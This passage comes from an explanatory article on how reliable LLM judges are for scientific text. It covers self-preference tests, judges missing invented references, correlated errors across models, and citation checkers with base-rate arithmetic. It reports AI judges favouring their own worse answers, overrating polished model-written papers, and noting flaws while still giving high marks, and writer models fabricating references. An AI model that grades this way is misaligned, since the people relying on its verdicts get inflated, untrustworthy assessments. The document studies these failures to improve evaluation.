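Even a harmful propensity of 86% doesn't prove that authorship matters. A model that gets a maths problem wrong may be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this with a substitution. They took cases in which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's, and measured the probability that the judge would still choose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and measured again. Because the judge wrote neither answer in the second comparison, only the difference between the two probabilities can count as self-preference:

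excess = P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

They applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. The results varied widely.

| Judge and task | Probability of picking its own inferior text | Excess over another model's inferior text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
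| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, maths | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. (The paper's abstract attaches the remaining 89.6% to the results that stayed significant, but the body of the paper attributes that share to the judges' uncertainty.)

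The 10.4% average includes negative results, so it understates the problem for some judges. For the two large models, about a third of the measured bias remained on factual questions. For GPT-4 on news summaries, the excess was negative, meaning it chose another model's inferior summary more often than its own. That result comes from 59 cases, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. The result still weakens the earlier evidence of self-preference on news summaries.

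The control also removes any preference the judge has for other models' writing. If the substitute answer is nearly as familiar as the judge's own, subtracting its result hides much of the effect of familiarity. So the 10.4% is best read as the share specific to the judge's own text, and it doesn't rule out a broader preference for text written by models.

Pombal and colleagues examined itemised grading by more recent judges, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. To separate self-preference from leniency, they calculated how often a judge passes a criterion that a text has failed, and divided the rate for its own texts by the rate for unrelated models' texts. A judge that wrongly passes 30% of failed criteria regardless of which model wrote the text is lenient, but its ratio is 1. If another judge wrongly passes 12% in its own texts and 10% in unrelated models' texts, its ratio is 1.2.

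On programming tasks, where running the code shows which criteria it meets, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. It was still between 7 and 15 when Pombal and colleagues compared items of similar difficulty. But GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so the ratio compares two small error rates. A more practical measure is how many extra points a model gives itself. On a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of other models did, after adjustment for its general leniency. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave itself 1.5 extra points, and one Llama model gave itself none.

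Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two texts than when they scored each text separately or checked it against criteria, though these tests left out GPT-5 and the Claude models because of their cost. Itemised grading is therefore less prone to self-preference than direct comparison, but not free of it. On the medical conversations, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for criteria about accuracy.

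### Evidence from scientific papers

All of these experiments used chat, summaries, test questions, code or medical conversations. Two recent studies examine scientific papers, but neither isolates self-preference in the strict sense.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine-learning conferences. They estimated from the vocabulary whether a language model had helped to write each document. At ICLR, model-assisted reviews gave higher scores than human reviews did, by 0.25 points on a 1 to 10 scale for papers written without a model's help and by 0.63 points for model-assisted papers. The larger difference for model-assisted papers seemed at first to show a bias towards model-assisted writing.

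Most of this apparent favouritism disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared model-assisted reviews with other reviews of the same paper. The extra generosity towards model-assisted papers fell from 0.38 points to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. Model-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers, which were more often model-assisted (6.2% of the lowest-rated group, compared with 2.2% of the highest). In one analysis, the researchers still found some favouritism towards papers of middling quality, but the paired comparison did not confirm it.

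The study is large and uses real reviews, but a person submitted each review and may have changed the mark. The vocabulary test also doesn't identify which model wrote a text, so it can detect a general preference for model-assisted writing but can't show whether a particular model favours its own.

In *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), two DeepSeek models wrote 100 complete papers on the same topics as 100 human-written ICLR submissions. The models predicted experimental results instead of running any experiments, with a limit on how large the reported improvements could be. Three judges nevertheless rated the generated papers higher on average than the human ones, on a scale of 1 to 10: GPT-5.5 by 0.33 points, DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.17 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.14.

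GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company, favoured the DeepSeek papers about twice as much as the DeepSeek judge did. If the main cause were a preference for a judge's own writing or that of related models, the DeepSeek judge should have favoured them most. The result fits a general preference for model-like writing better. Human papers also scored higher after a language model rewrote 40% of their text while keeping the content, with the average rising from 5.69 to 5.94.

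Thirteen people with graduate-level training in computer science then compared the 15 pairs in which the judges had most favoured the generated paper. They chose the human-written paper in 57% of their decisions and the generated one in 33%. Selecting pairs this way makes disagreement more likely, because the largest gaps will include the judges' largest errors. The result shows that the judges were often wrong about these pairs, but not how often they are wrong in general.

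### Running the test on scientific text

An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular judge favours its own scientific writing can combine these methods:

1. **Collect comparable texts.** Ask the judge and at least two unrelated models to write on the same topics, with the same sources and length limit.
2. **Hide the authors.** Remove model names and distinctive formatting. As the title of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) indicates, author labels can bias a judge in both directions.
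3. **Decide which text is better without using the judge.** Have at least two experts compare each pair without knowing the authors. Check the references first and give the experts the results, or they may miss the same errors as the judge.
4. **Ask the judge to compare each pair in both orders.** Count opposite verdicts as a tie, and report how many there were.
5. **Apply the formula.** Calculate the judge's agreement with the experts separately for pairs in which they preferred its text and pairs in which they preferred the other, and subtract.
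6. **Run the substitution control.** Take the pairs in which the experts preferred the other text. Replace the judge's text with a third model's text that the experts also ranked below that rival, ideally one with a similar number of false references.
7. **Give the same pairs to an unrelated judge.** If it favours the first judge's texts just as often, then authorship is probably not the reason.

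In the invented example from earlier, the judge picked its own survey in 32 of the 80 pairs in which people preferred the other one. Suppose it also picks the substitute survey in 26 of those 80. It then picks its own survey only six more times than the substitute, which is about a fifth of its 32 mistaken choices. A difference of six pairs could well be chance, unless nearly all the verdicts that changed with the substitution went in the same direction.

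Even the uncontrolled result of 0.30 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.18 to 0.42. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group of 80. Experts rarely rank a strong model's text below a rival's, so the evaluator may need many topics to collect enough pairs in which they do.

Because expert comparisons are expensive, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify answers of similar quality. The two models scored general-purpose answers from 20 models on five criteria, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 out of 10. They then measured how often a judge chose its own answer from an equal pair, and subtracted a baseline calculated without the judge's answers. The scoring cost about $78, compared with an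 estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human work. On deliberately difficult cases, the method agreed with three experts about which answers were equal 79.8% of the time.

This shortcut is especially risky for scientific text because, if both scoring models miss a false reference, they may rate an inaccurate survey as equal to an accurate one. The evaluator should therefore also match the texts on the results of their reference checks.

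Evaluators who use marks instead of comparisons can adapt the calculation that produced GPT-5's 4.6-point bonus. They have a panel of other models score the same texts and work out how far the judge's marks exceed the panel's. Suppose a judge gives its own paper 4.6 out of 5, the panel gives it 4.2, and the judge's marks average 0.3 higher than the panel's across all the texts. Then 0.3 of the 0.4 difference is leniency relative to the panel, and 0.1 is self-preference. The panel may be lenient too, so measuring the judge's full leniency requires a comparison with experts.

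If the test finds self-preference, the evaluator can reduce it. Yang and colleagues lowered it by 31.5% on average by having the judge score separate criteria instead of making one overall choice. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from different model families reduced it but didn't remove it. Evidence for step-by-step reasoning is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, while Roytburg and colleagues, using their control, found inconsistent effects, including increases in some Qwen models.

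### Why self-preference explains only part of the divergence

Self-preference affects how a judge compares texts, whereas a reference check assesses each text separately. Removing self-preference would change which survey the judge prefers, but the judge could still overrate both. For example, if two surveys each contain ten invented references, a judge with no self-preference may choose fairly between them and still give both 4.6 out of 5.

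Judges unrelated to the writing model also overlook false references, as two did in Ahmed and colleagues' study of clinical text. When the judges received a report on which references were real and relevant, their average mark for verifiability fell by about 3 points on a scale of 1 to 5, or three-quarters of the range. When GPT-5 judged medical conversations, it favoured itself by less than a twentieth of the scale used there. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but missing evidence had a far larger effect than self-preference in these two cases.

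A judge does not always rank its own writing first. In PaperRecon, a test of model-written papers, a GPT-5.4 judge did not rank GPT-5.4's papers highest.

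## Errors a judge misses when it relies on how the text reads

Missing evidence has such a large effect because a false statement can read exactly like a true one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from a collection of answers in which people had marked the errors. Someone wanted to know what it costs, on average, to build a second storey onto a house. The system found three passages but replied that they didn't contain enough information to say. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs, and a careful system should decline to guess when it lacks information. When the same judge also received the passages, it flagged the reply because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

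The same reply would be correct if the passages lacked the price. A judge without the passages cannot check whether they did, because it has only the reply's wording and what it learned in training. A better judge alone would therefore not solve the problem.

### How a model composes a reference

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that writes a reference without looking it up predicts it piece by piece, as it does any other text. Within a research field, certain names, venues and technical terms often occur together. In machine learning, for example, "Vaswani" is a likely author and NeurIPS a likely venue. References also follow a rigid template, so a model can fill each slot with something likely and produce an entry that looks right even if no such paper exists. One NeurIPS 2025 paper cites an article on watermarking source code by "Alex Brown and James Wilson"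 in the "Journal of Software Engineering". Xu and colleagues could not find the article in any major database.

The same process produces a correct reference when the paper is famous, because the paper's details appear many times in the training text. When Xu and colleagues repeatedly asked models for references, the titles that recurred most often belonged to well-known papers, while invented references varied more between runs. But a reader who sees a reference only once can't compare runs, and real and invented references have the same form.

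A judge without the source relies on the same associations as the writer. A familiar author, a sensible title and a respected venue made the writer likely to produce the reference, and they also make it look credible to the judge.

### Thirteen models asked whether references are real

Xu and colleagues tested whether models can recognise invalid references. They gave 100 references from published papers, one at a time, to 13 models released between December 2024 and September 2025. People had established that 50 were valid and 50 were not. The models could search the web and reason step by step, but on average they classified only 38 correctly, fewer than the roughly 50 expected from guessing.

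| Model | Valid references accepted | Invalid references accepted | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-4.5 | 6 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 56 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 31 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 47 |
| GPT-5 | 8 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 27 |
| **Average of all 13** | **15 of 50** | **27 of 50** | **38** |

On average, the models rejected 70% of the valid references and accepted 54% of the invalid ones. ERNIE-4.5 scored best only because it called 94 of the 100 references invalid.

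A model that accepts references at random scores about 50%, whether it accepts most of them or only a few. If it accepts 90%, for example, it gets about 45 of the 50 valid references and 5 of the 50 invalid ones right. To score below 50%, a model has to accept invalid references more often than valid ones, and 12 of the 13 models did. With 100 references, a score between about 40% and 60% could be chance, but eight models scored below 40%.

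Judging by appearance could produce this pattern, because an invented reference is made of typical parts, while a real one may have an odd title, a misspelling or an obscure venue. The choice of references may have strengthened the effect. The study's hand-checked entries included many real references that the researchers' software had failed to match, and if the test used these, its valid references looked stranger than usual. Some invalid entries were garbled versions of real papers, which a model might recognise and accept. All 13 models judged the same 100 references, so an unusual sample would have affected every score.

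Web search can mislead a judge too. One garbled title appears in 16 conference papers, and Google Scholar lists 220 citations of it. A model that searches for this title will find papers that cite it, and those papers could look like confirmation.

Most entries in an ordinary reference list are real, so false alarms would be a bigger problem than missed invalid references. At the average rates, a model checking 38 real references and two invalid ones would reject about 27 of the real ones and catch one of the invalid ones.

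### Why a second model often makes the same mistake

An evaluator might add a judge from another company in the hope that it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In one collection, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

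Some of this agreement would occur even if the models' training had nothing in common, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs did. Pairs of more accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. More accurate judges may therefore have a larger proportion of their errors in common.

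Kim and colleagues then had some of the models judge answers, using each judge's own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers to questions they had gotten wrong themselves.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, provide a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim, which they call *false agreement*. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that the two judges accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated:

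false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each of two judges accepts 30% of false claims. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of those claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 16.6%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 14.5%, but keeping it at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 25% reduces it to 13.0%. A second judge that is different but less accurate may therefore make the pair worse.

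The two correlations in this example are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured for pairs of models from the same family (0.36) and from different families (0.26). They tested 15 models and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. With one method of reading that activity, false agreement was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Choosing a judge from a different family made little difference to the number of false claims that both models missed.

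Larger panels have the same weakness. Gorbett and colleagues cite a result by Kohli (2026) that nine leading judges together provide only about as much information as two independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors that one automated judge made on medical conversations. Three language models repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. None of these experiments used scientific references, so the figures may not carry over, but a unanimous panel is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges.

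### Questions the judge cannot answer itself

A judge is also much less reliable on questions it would get wrong itself. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with answers, and added 40 questions on maths and reasoning. Experts marked 1,200 answers from six models as correct or incorrect. Five of the models then judged pairs of answers, choosing the correct one where, according to the experts, one was right and the other wrong.

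The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| What GPT-4o had for comparison | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

On the questions GPT-4o got wrong, seeing an expert's answer raised its grading agreement from 0.30 to 0.83, so these questions were hard to grade mostly because it lacked the correct answer. Its grading got worse when it used its own answer as a guide, because it was then grading against a wrong answer.

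A model that writes scientific text and a model that judges it are both likely to know little about recent or obscure papers. The share of invalid references generated by Xu and colleagues' models rose from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. A judge trained on similar text will probably also know least about recent papers, so it will be worst at spotting invented references with recent dates, which is where they are most common.

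### Planted errors in research reports

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on long research reports and on the records of how automated systems produced them. A language model planted one error in a copy of each text, such as a citation that doesn't support its claim, and left the rest unchanged. Two people checked each pair, and 472 pairs entered the test. A judge scored the original and the altered copy separately and succeeded if it gave the original the higher score.

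The best of 14 judges gave the faulty copy the lower score in 45.7% of pairs with errors in reasoning, 54.5% of those with errors in the use of search and other tools, and 47.5% of those with errors in the finished report. A rate below 50% is not necessarily worse than guessing, because a tie counts as a failure and ties are common when a judge scores on a short scale of whole numbers. For example, a judge that ignored the errors and tied in 40% of pairs would succeed in about 30% by luck.

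Judges had particular trouble detecting errors about evidence in the records of tool use. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 10 of the 11 pairs in which the system had chosen the wrong tool, but on only 20 of the 54 in which the sources didn't support a statement. Claude Opus 4.7, the best judge on those 54 pairs, succeeded on 28. The records included what the tools had returned, so these judges had evidence to check the statements against and often failed to use it. The pattern was less consistent in finished reports. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 51.8% on problems with evidence and 39.7% on problems with relevance, while GPT-5.4 scored 33.7% and 39.7%.

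Judges did better when they scored only the passage containing the error instead of the whole report. GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 38% to 55%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 33% to 57%. One bad sentence has little effect on the impression a long report makes, but it can dominate a short passage. The researchers knew which passage to submit, though. An evaluator who didn't know would have to submit every passage, and false alarms on the sound ones would add up.

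### Polished writing as a signal of sound work

People also judge research partly by its prose, and for human-written papers this once had some justification. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. The group, whose leaders include Mathijs de Vaan of the University of California, Berkeley, measured how complex the writing was with the Flesch reading ease score:

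reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

They reversed the sign so that longer sentences and words gave a higher complexity score. As a rough measure of quality, they recorded whether preprints posted from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of a language model's help, but with a lower chance among model-assisted papers. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR in 2024. Before language models, writing a precise and elaborate paper took effort, and researchers who put that effort into the text had often put it into the research too. A model can write such prose for research of any quality.

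Complexity differs from polish, although the researchers found a similar reversal for promotional language. They inferred model use from the vocabulary of abstracts, which misses authors who edited heavily. The models of that period were also weaker than current ones. The study can't show that using a model caused the lower publication rate, because authors with weaker results may have relied on models more.

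The study did not test automated judges either. But these judges were trained on human writing, in which elaborate prose tended to accompany stronger work. If they learned that association, they would now overrate model-written papers.

### Noticing an error without lowering the mark

A judge can also point out an error and still give a high mark, as the auditor of research records described earlier did with planted flaws. In *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), model reviewers often raised concerns about the integrity of fabricated papers but still gave them scores high enough for acceptance.

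Part of the problem may be that judges treat errors as less serious than experts do. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four models graded 224 answers from high-school maths exams, using a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme. No model matched the expert's mark exactly in more than 38% of cases, while a second human marker matched it in 82% of a sample of 50.

Mao and colleagues examined 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's mark was off by at least two points. In 26, the disagreement was about how serious an error was, and Gemini often gave partial credit after a calculation mistake where the scheme allowed none. In another 20, it penalised gaps in the argument too lightly. School maths is very different from a literature survey, and Gemini matched the experts much more often on solutions written by models (68%). Still, the study shows that a judge can fail to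 apply clear rules strictly even when it has the right solution.

An evaluator can compare the judge's comments with its mark to find out why a text with a known error scored well. If the comments never mention the error, the judge probably missed it. If they describe the error and the mark is still high, the evaluator should make the deduction instead of leaving it to the judge, for example by subtracting a fixed number of points for each confirmed error.

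### What changes when the judge has the source

Kumar and colleagues gave three judges the same claims with and without a source. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, where 0.5 is chance, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Even with the source, about a fifth of the verdicts were wrong, counting sound and faulty claims equally.

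When given only the most relevant 11% of the source text, the judge found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole text. But when Kumar and colleagues substituted a plausible but wrong document of the same length, the number of false alarms per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9. Attaching the wrong paper to a claim may therefore do more harm than attaching nothing.

A reference answer is not always a good substitute for the source. When a judge assessed news summaries, giving it the article improved its precision (the share of its complaints that are justified), but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement. The judge may have treated harmless differences from the reference as errors, since there are many acceptable ways to summarise an article. A reference did help for questions with a single answer, as it had in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment.

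The reference answer also has to be correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that a deliberately wrong reference lowered the judges' agreement with experts from 0.46 to 0.21 on questions that GPT-4o could answer. They also reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, the question set from Zheng and colleagues' original study of judges, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

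A judge can miss errors even when it has a correct reference to check against. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o graded legal exam papers written by language models, using the criteria and the correct legal analysis. Its marks for style and language were similar to those of the human examiners, but it overlooked many of the legal weaknesses they had found. It gave one of the weakest papers 85 points and the best one 90. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that verdicts also become unreliable when the reference contradicts what the judge learned in training. A judge may therefore reject an accurate account of a new scientific finding because the finding overturns an older view.

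An invented reference has no source to give the judge, so the judge needs a search result showing that the paper could not be found. The judges in Ahmed and colleagues' study received such results and lowered their marks sharply. The 13 models in Xu and colleagues' test had to search for themselves and mostly failed.

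## Checking that the references exist

Someone has to look up every reference to give a judge that missing search result. Xu and colleagues built an open-source program, CiteVerifier, to do this. It uses a language model only to reread badly formatted entries. A fixed rule decides which references pass, so an evaluator can trace each verdict to a search result.

### From a line of text to a verdict

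CiteVerifier handles each reference in this order and stops when it finds a match:

1. It parses the reference. A program called GROBID reads the PDF and separates the entry into title, authors, venue and year.
2. It looks in its own store of earlier results, which saves a new search for papers that many others cite.
3. It queries DBLP, an index of computer-science publications, and then Google Scholar.
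4. It searches the web, which can turn up technical reports, preprints and papers too recent for the databases.
5. It parses the reference again. GROBID may have garbled the title, so a language model extracts the details from the original text and the searches start over.

If all of this fails, CiteVerifier flags the reference as invalid.

To decide whether a search result matches, the program compares titles by *edit distance*, the number of single characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other. The usual way to convert this into a similarity, which Khajavi and colleagues use in CiteCheck, is:

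similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer title)

CiteVerifier keeps the highest similarity score among the candidates and passes the reference only if that score is above 0.9. Eight wrong characters are enough to fail an 80-character title, and three are enough to fail a 30-character one. Most titles therefore pass with a typo, but a wrong word may make one fail.

Sixteen conference papers cite "AugMix: A Simple Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty under Data Shift", but the real title is "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". With punctuation removed, the longer title has 77 characters, and turning one title into the other takes 33 edits. The similarity is therefore 1 − 33/77 = 0.57, so the reference fails even though the paper exists. Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference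 submissions, returns the wrong title, and the error may have started there.

### Why the threshold is 0.9

Xu and colleagues compared references from published papers with references generated by language models. Only 0.4% of the references from published papers had a similarity of 0.9 or less, mostly because of scanning errors, hyphenation and typos, compared with 50.3% of the generated ones. A threshold above 0.9 would reject more real papers over small errors, and a lower one would accept more invented titles that resemble real ones.

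Many generated references are real and should pass the check, so the 50.3% does not measure the share of fakes that the threshold catches. A hand check of 800 generated references, half of which had passed, is better evidence of the threshold's accuracy. All 400 that passed were real, and 392 of the 400 that failed were invalid. The other eight were real works that the program had wrongly rejected. Four of those were not papers, and three were poorly indexed.

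### Checking authors, years and identifiers too

CiteVerifier checks only titles, so it passes a reference with a real title and invented authors. It can also pass an invented title that differs from a real one by a word. The listed authors often reveal that a reference is fabricated. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker that flagged 94 of 100 confirmed fabrications from NeurIPS 2025 papers, mainly because the listed authors matched no real paper. The test included no genuine references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100.

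CiteCheck compares the other details as well. It looks for the closest real publication in the preprint server arXiv and three large databases (Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex), then on the web. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares the reference with the retrieved record and scores the match from 0 to 10. A score of 7.25 or more counts as an exact match, a score below 1.25 as a major error, and anything in between as a minor error. Khajavi and colleagues set these cut-offs on 190 physics references and tested them on 792 others.

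CiteCheck classified 88.9% of the test references correctly. The same Claude model reached 83.2% with ordinary web search and 27 worked examples, and 70.1% with neither. When a link leads to a real paper with a very different title, the model may give the working link too much weight, so CiteCheck uses a second model call to review these cases. Without the review, accuracy fell to 84.9%.

CiteCheck was almost perfect at recognising wholly invented papers and weakest on references that got a detail of a real paper wrong. The first result may overstate how well it works in practice. GPT-4o-mini wrote the fakes, with instructions to put a made-up name in each title, such as "Temporal Dynamics of Quantum Gravitational Waves Using the HelioTrace Method", and fabrications in real papers can be much harder to spot. Physics is also an easy field to check references in, since 85% of the original references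 led to arXiv.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule. Its checker gives 1 or 0 to each of five details (title, authors, identifier, venue and year) and multiplies them, so one wrong detail makes a reference "fake". The checker tolerates differences in how names are written, and in the year and venue when a preprint later appeared in a journal. It correctly classified 96.6% of 6,086 references in a test with artificial errors, and 94.9% of 3,356 in a test with errors from real manuscripts.

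In the test behind the second figure, 2,889 of the 3,356 references were sound, so a program that accepted everything would have been 86.1% accurate. Overall accuracy is therefore less useful than separate counts of the real references a checker rejects and the faulty ones it catches.

| Checker | Real references rejected, artificial errors | Real references rejected, natural errors | Faulty references caught, natural errors |
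|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 4% | 5% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 14% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% | 78% |
| GPTZero (a commercial service) | 17% | 47% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% | 75% |

GPT-5.2 rejected none of the real references in the first test and almost half of them in the second. Shi and colleagues argue that the artificial errors represent natural ones fairly because GPTZero caught the same share of both. But GPTZero's false alarms nearly tripled between the two tests, so the artificial test did not predict well how a checker treats real references. Shi and colleagues also found that general-purpose models do not reliably run a search when told to, and that it is often unclear where their evidence came from.

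Searching databases can make a checker wrongly flag more valid references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests checkers on valid entries and on entries with 14 kinds of error. From memory alone, GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the faulty entries and wrongly flagged 41% of the valid ones. With up to five database lookups per entry, it caught 97% of the faulty entries but wrongly flagged 48% of the valid ones, because it tended to flag an entry as soon as one lookup found nothing. CiteVerifier avoids this mistake by trying the next source.

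Kim and colleagues got much better results when they ran their own database program first and passed only the undecided entries to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The combination caught 99% of the faulty entries and wrongly flagged 4% of the valid ones. They had developed the program alongside the benchmark and treat the result as an upper bound.

Newer models have also become better at spotting faulty references without looking them up. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the faulty entries and wrongly flagged 15% of the valid ones, far better than the 13 models that Xu and colleagues tested on recognising invalid references. Most of HALLMARK's valid entries came from large machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, which such models' training data covers well. Most of the models tested too often flagged valid papers published after their training ended.

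These studies differ on which errors make a reference fake. CiteVerifier passes a real paper with the wrong venue, CiteCheck treats it as a minor error, and CiteAudit labels it fake. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, counts a reference as hallucinated only if it contains details that are provably made up, so a missing author doesn't qualify. In HALLMARK, the top-ranked checker changed when such borderline cases were counted differently. An evaluator should therefore report untraceable works separately from real works with wrong details.

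### Why most flags can be wrong

Xu and colleagues ran CiteVerifier on 2,199,409 references from papers at eight conferences on artificial intelligence and computer security. After they removed text-extraction errors, 2,530 flagged references remained. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these by hand, each reference at least twice. They found that 1,301 were real papers and 490 were websites, blogs and other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid, of which 603 were untraceable and 136 had wrong details.

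Only 29% of the references the program flagged were invalid, although it wrongly flagged just 1,791 of about 2.2 million valid references, or fewer than one in a thousand. Invalid references were even rarer than these false flags, at about one in 3,000, so most flags were wrong. On generated references, about half of which were invalid, 98% of the flags in the hand-checked sample were right. The program and threshold were the same, and the main difference was the *base rate*, the share of references that are invalid.

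If b is the base rate, d the share of invalid references that a checker catches and f the share of valid ones that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The next table applies CiteAudit's rates from the test with natural errors (d = 95.1%, f = 5.2%) to 10,000 references.

| Base rate | Invalid references caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
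|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, the average for generated references | 4,754 | 258 | 95% |
| 14%, the best of the 13 models | 1,331 | 444 | 75% |
| 0.034%, the conference papers | 3 | 516 | 0.6% |

The last row is somewhat unfair to CiteAudit, which also looks for wrong authors and years, errors that are more common than untraceable titles. But the row shows why a checker that is 95% accurate can be nearly useless for screening published papers and still work well on a model's draft. Someone evaluating generated text will usually be closer to the first two rows.

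Automated checkers often flag sound references, so a person should confirm a flag before anyone lowers a text's score because of it. Kim and colleagues note that ICLR used an automated checker in 2026 and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, but also reported a significant rate of false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five public checkers on 104 references that they had verified by hand. The checkers caught between 18 and 32 of the 33 problematic references, but they also flagged between 20 and 53 of the 71 sound ones.

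Invalid references that a checker misses are harder to count, because nobody normally looks at the ones that pass. Xu and colleagues drew 400 of the conference references that CiteVerifier had accepted and found none that were invalid. This suggests that the rate is low, but it could still be as high as about 0.75% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would be more than 16,000 of the 2.2 million references. The 739 confirmed cases are therefore a minimum, as Xu and colleagues say.

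### Real works that the databases miss

A failed search means that the program did not find the work, but the work may still exist. The simplest examples are the 490 non-academic sources in Xu and colleagues' study. A software repository or a blog post can be a legitimate source, but we shouldn't expect a bibliographic database to list it.

Searches can miss academic works too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), who searched for 111 million references for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, report difficulty with journals in languages other than English, small venues and heavily mathematical documents. In some fields, authors leave titles out of their references, which makes a title search impossible. Xu and colleagues also list internal reports and papers with restricted access as hard to find.

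The share of references that seem not to exist depends on how thoroughly the checker looks. Zhao and colleagues' first search found no match for 4.9% of references. That fell to 2.33% when they used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources, and to 1.54% when they extracted the titles again. They then turned to Google Scholar, but the earlier steps had already shown that more than two-thirds of the missing matches were not due to invented papers.

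A second database can make a similar difference. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 904 references that appeared to cite computing education venues but had no automatic link to a publication of the ACM, the field's main professional society. A title search in Semantic Scholar found matches for all but 239. Those still needed a manual search before anyone could call them fabricated.

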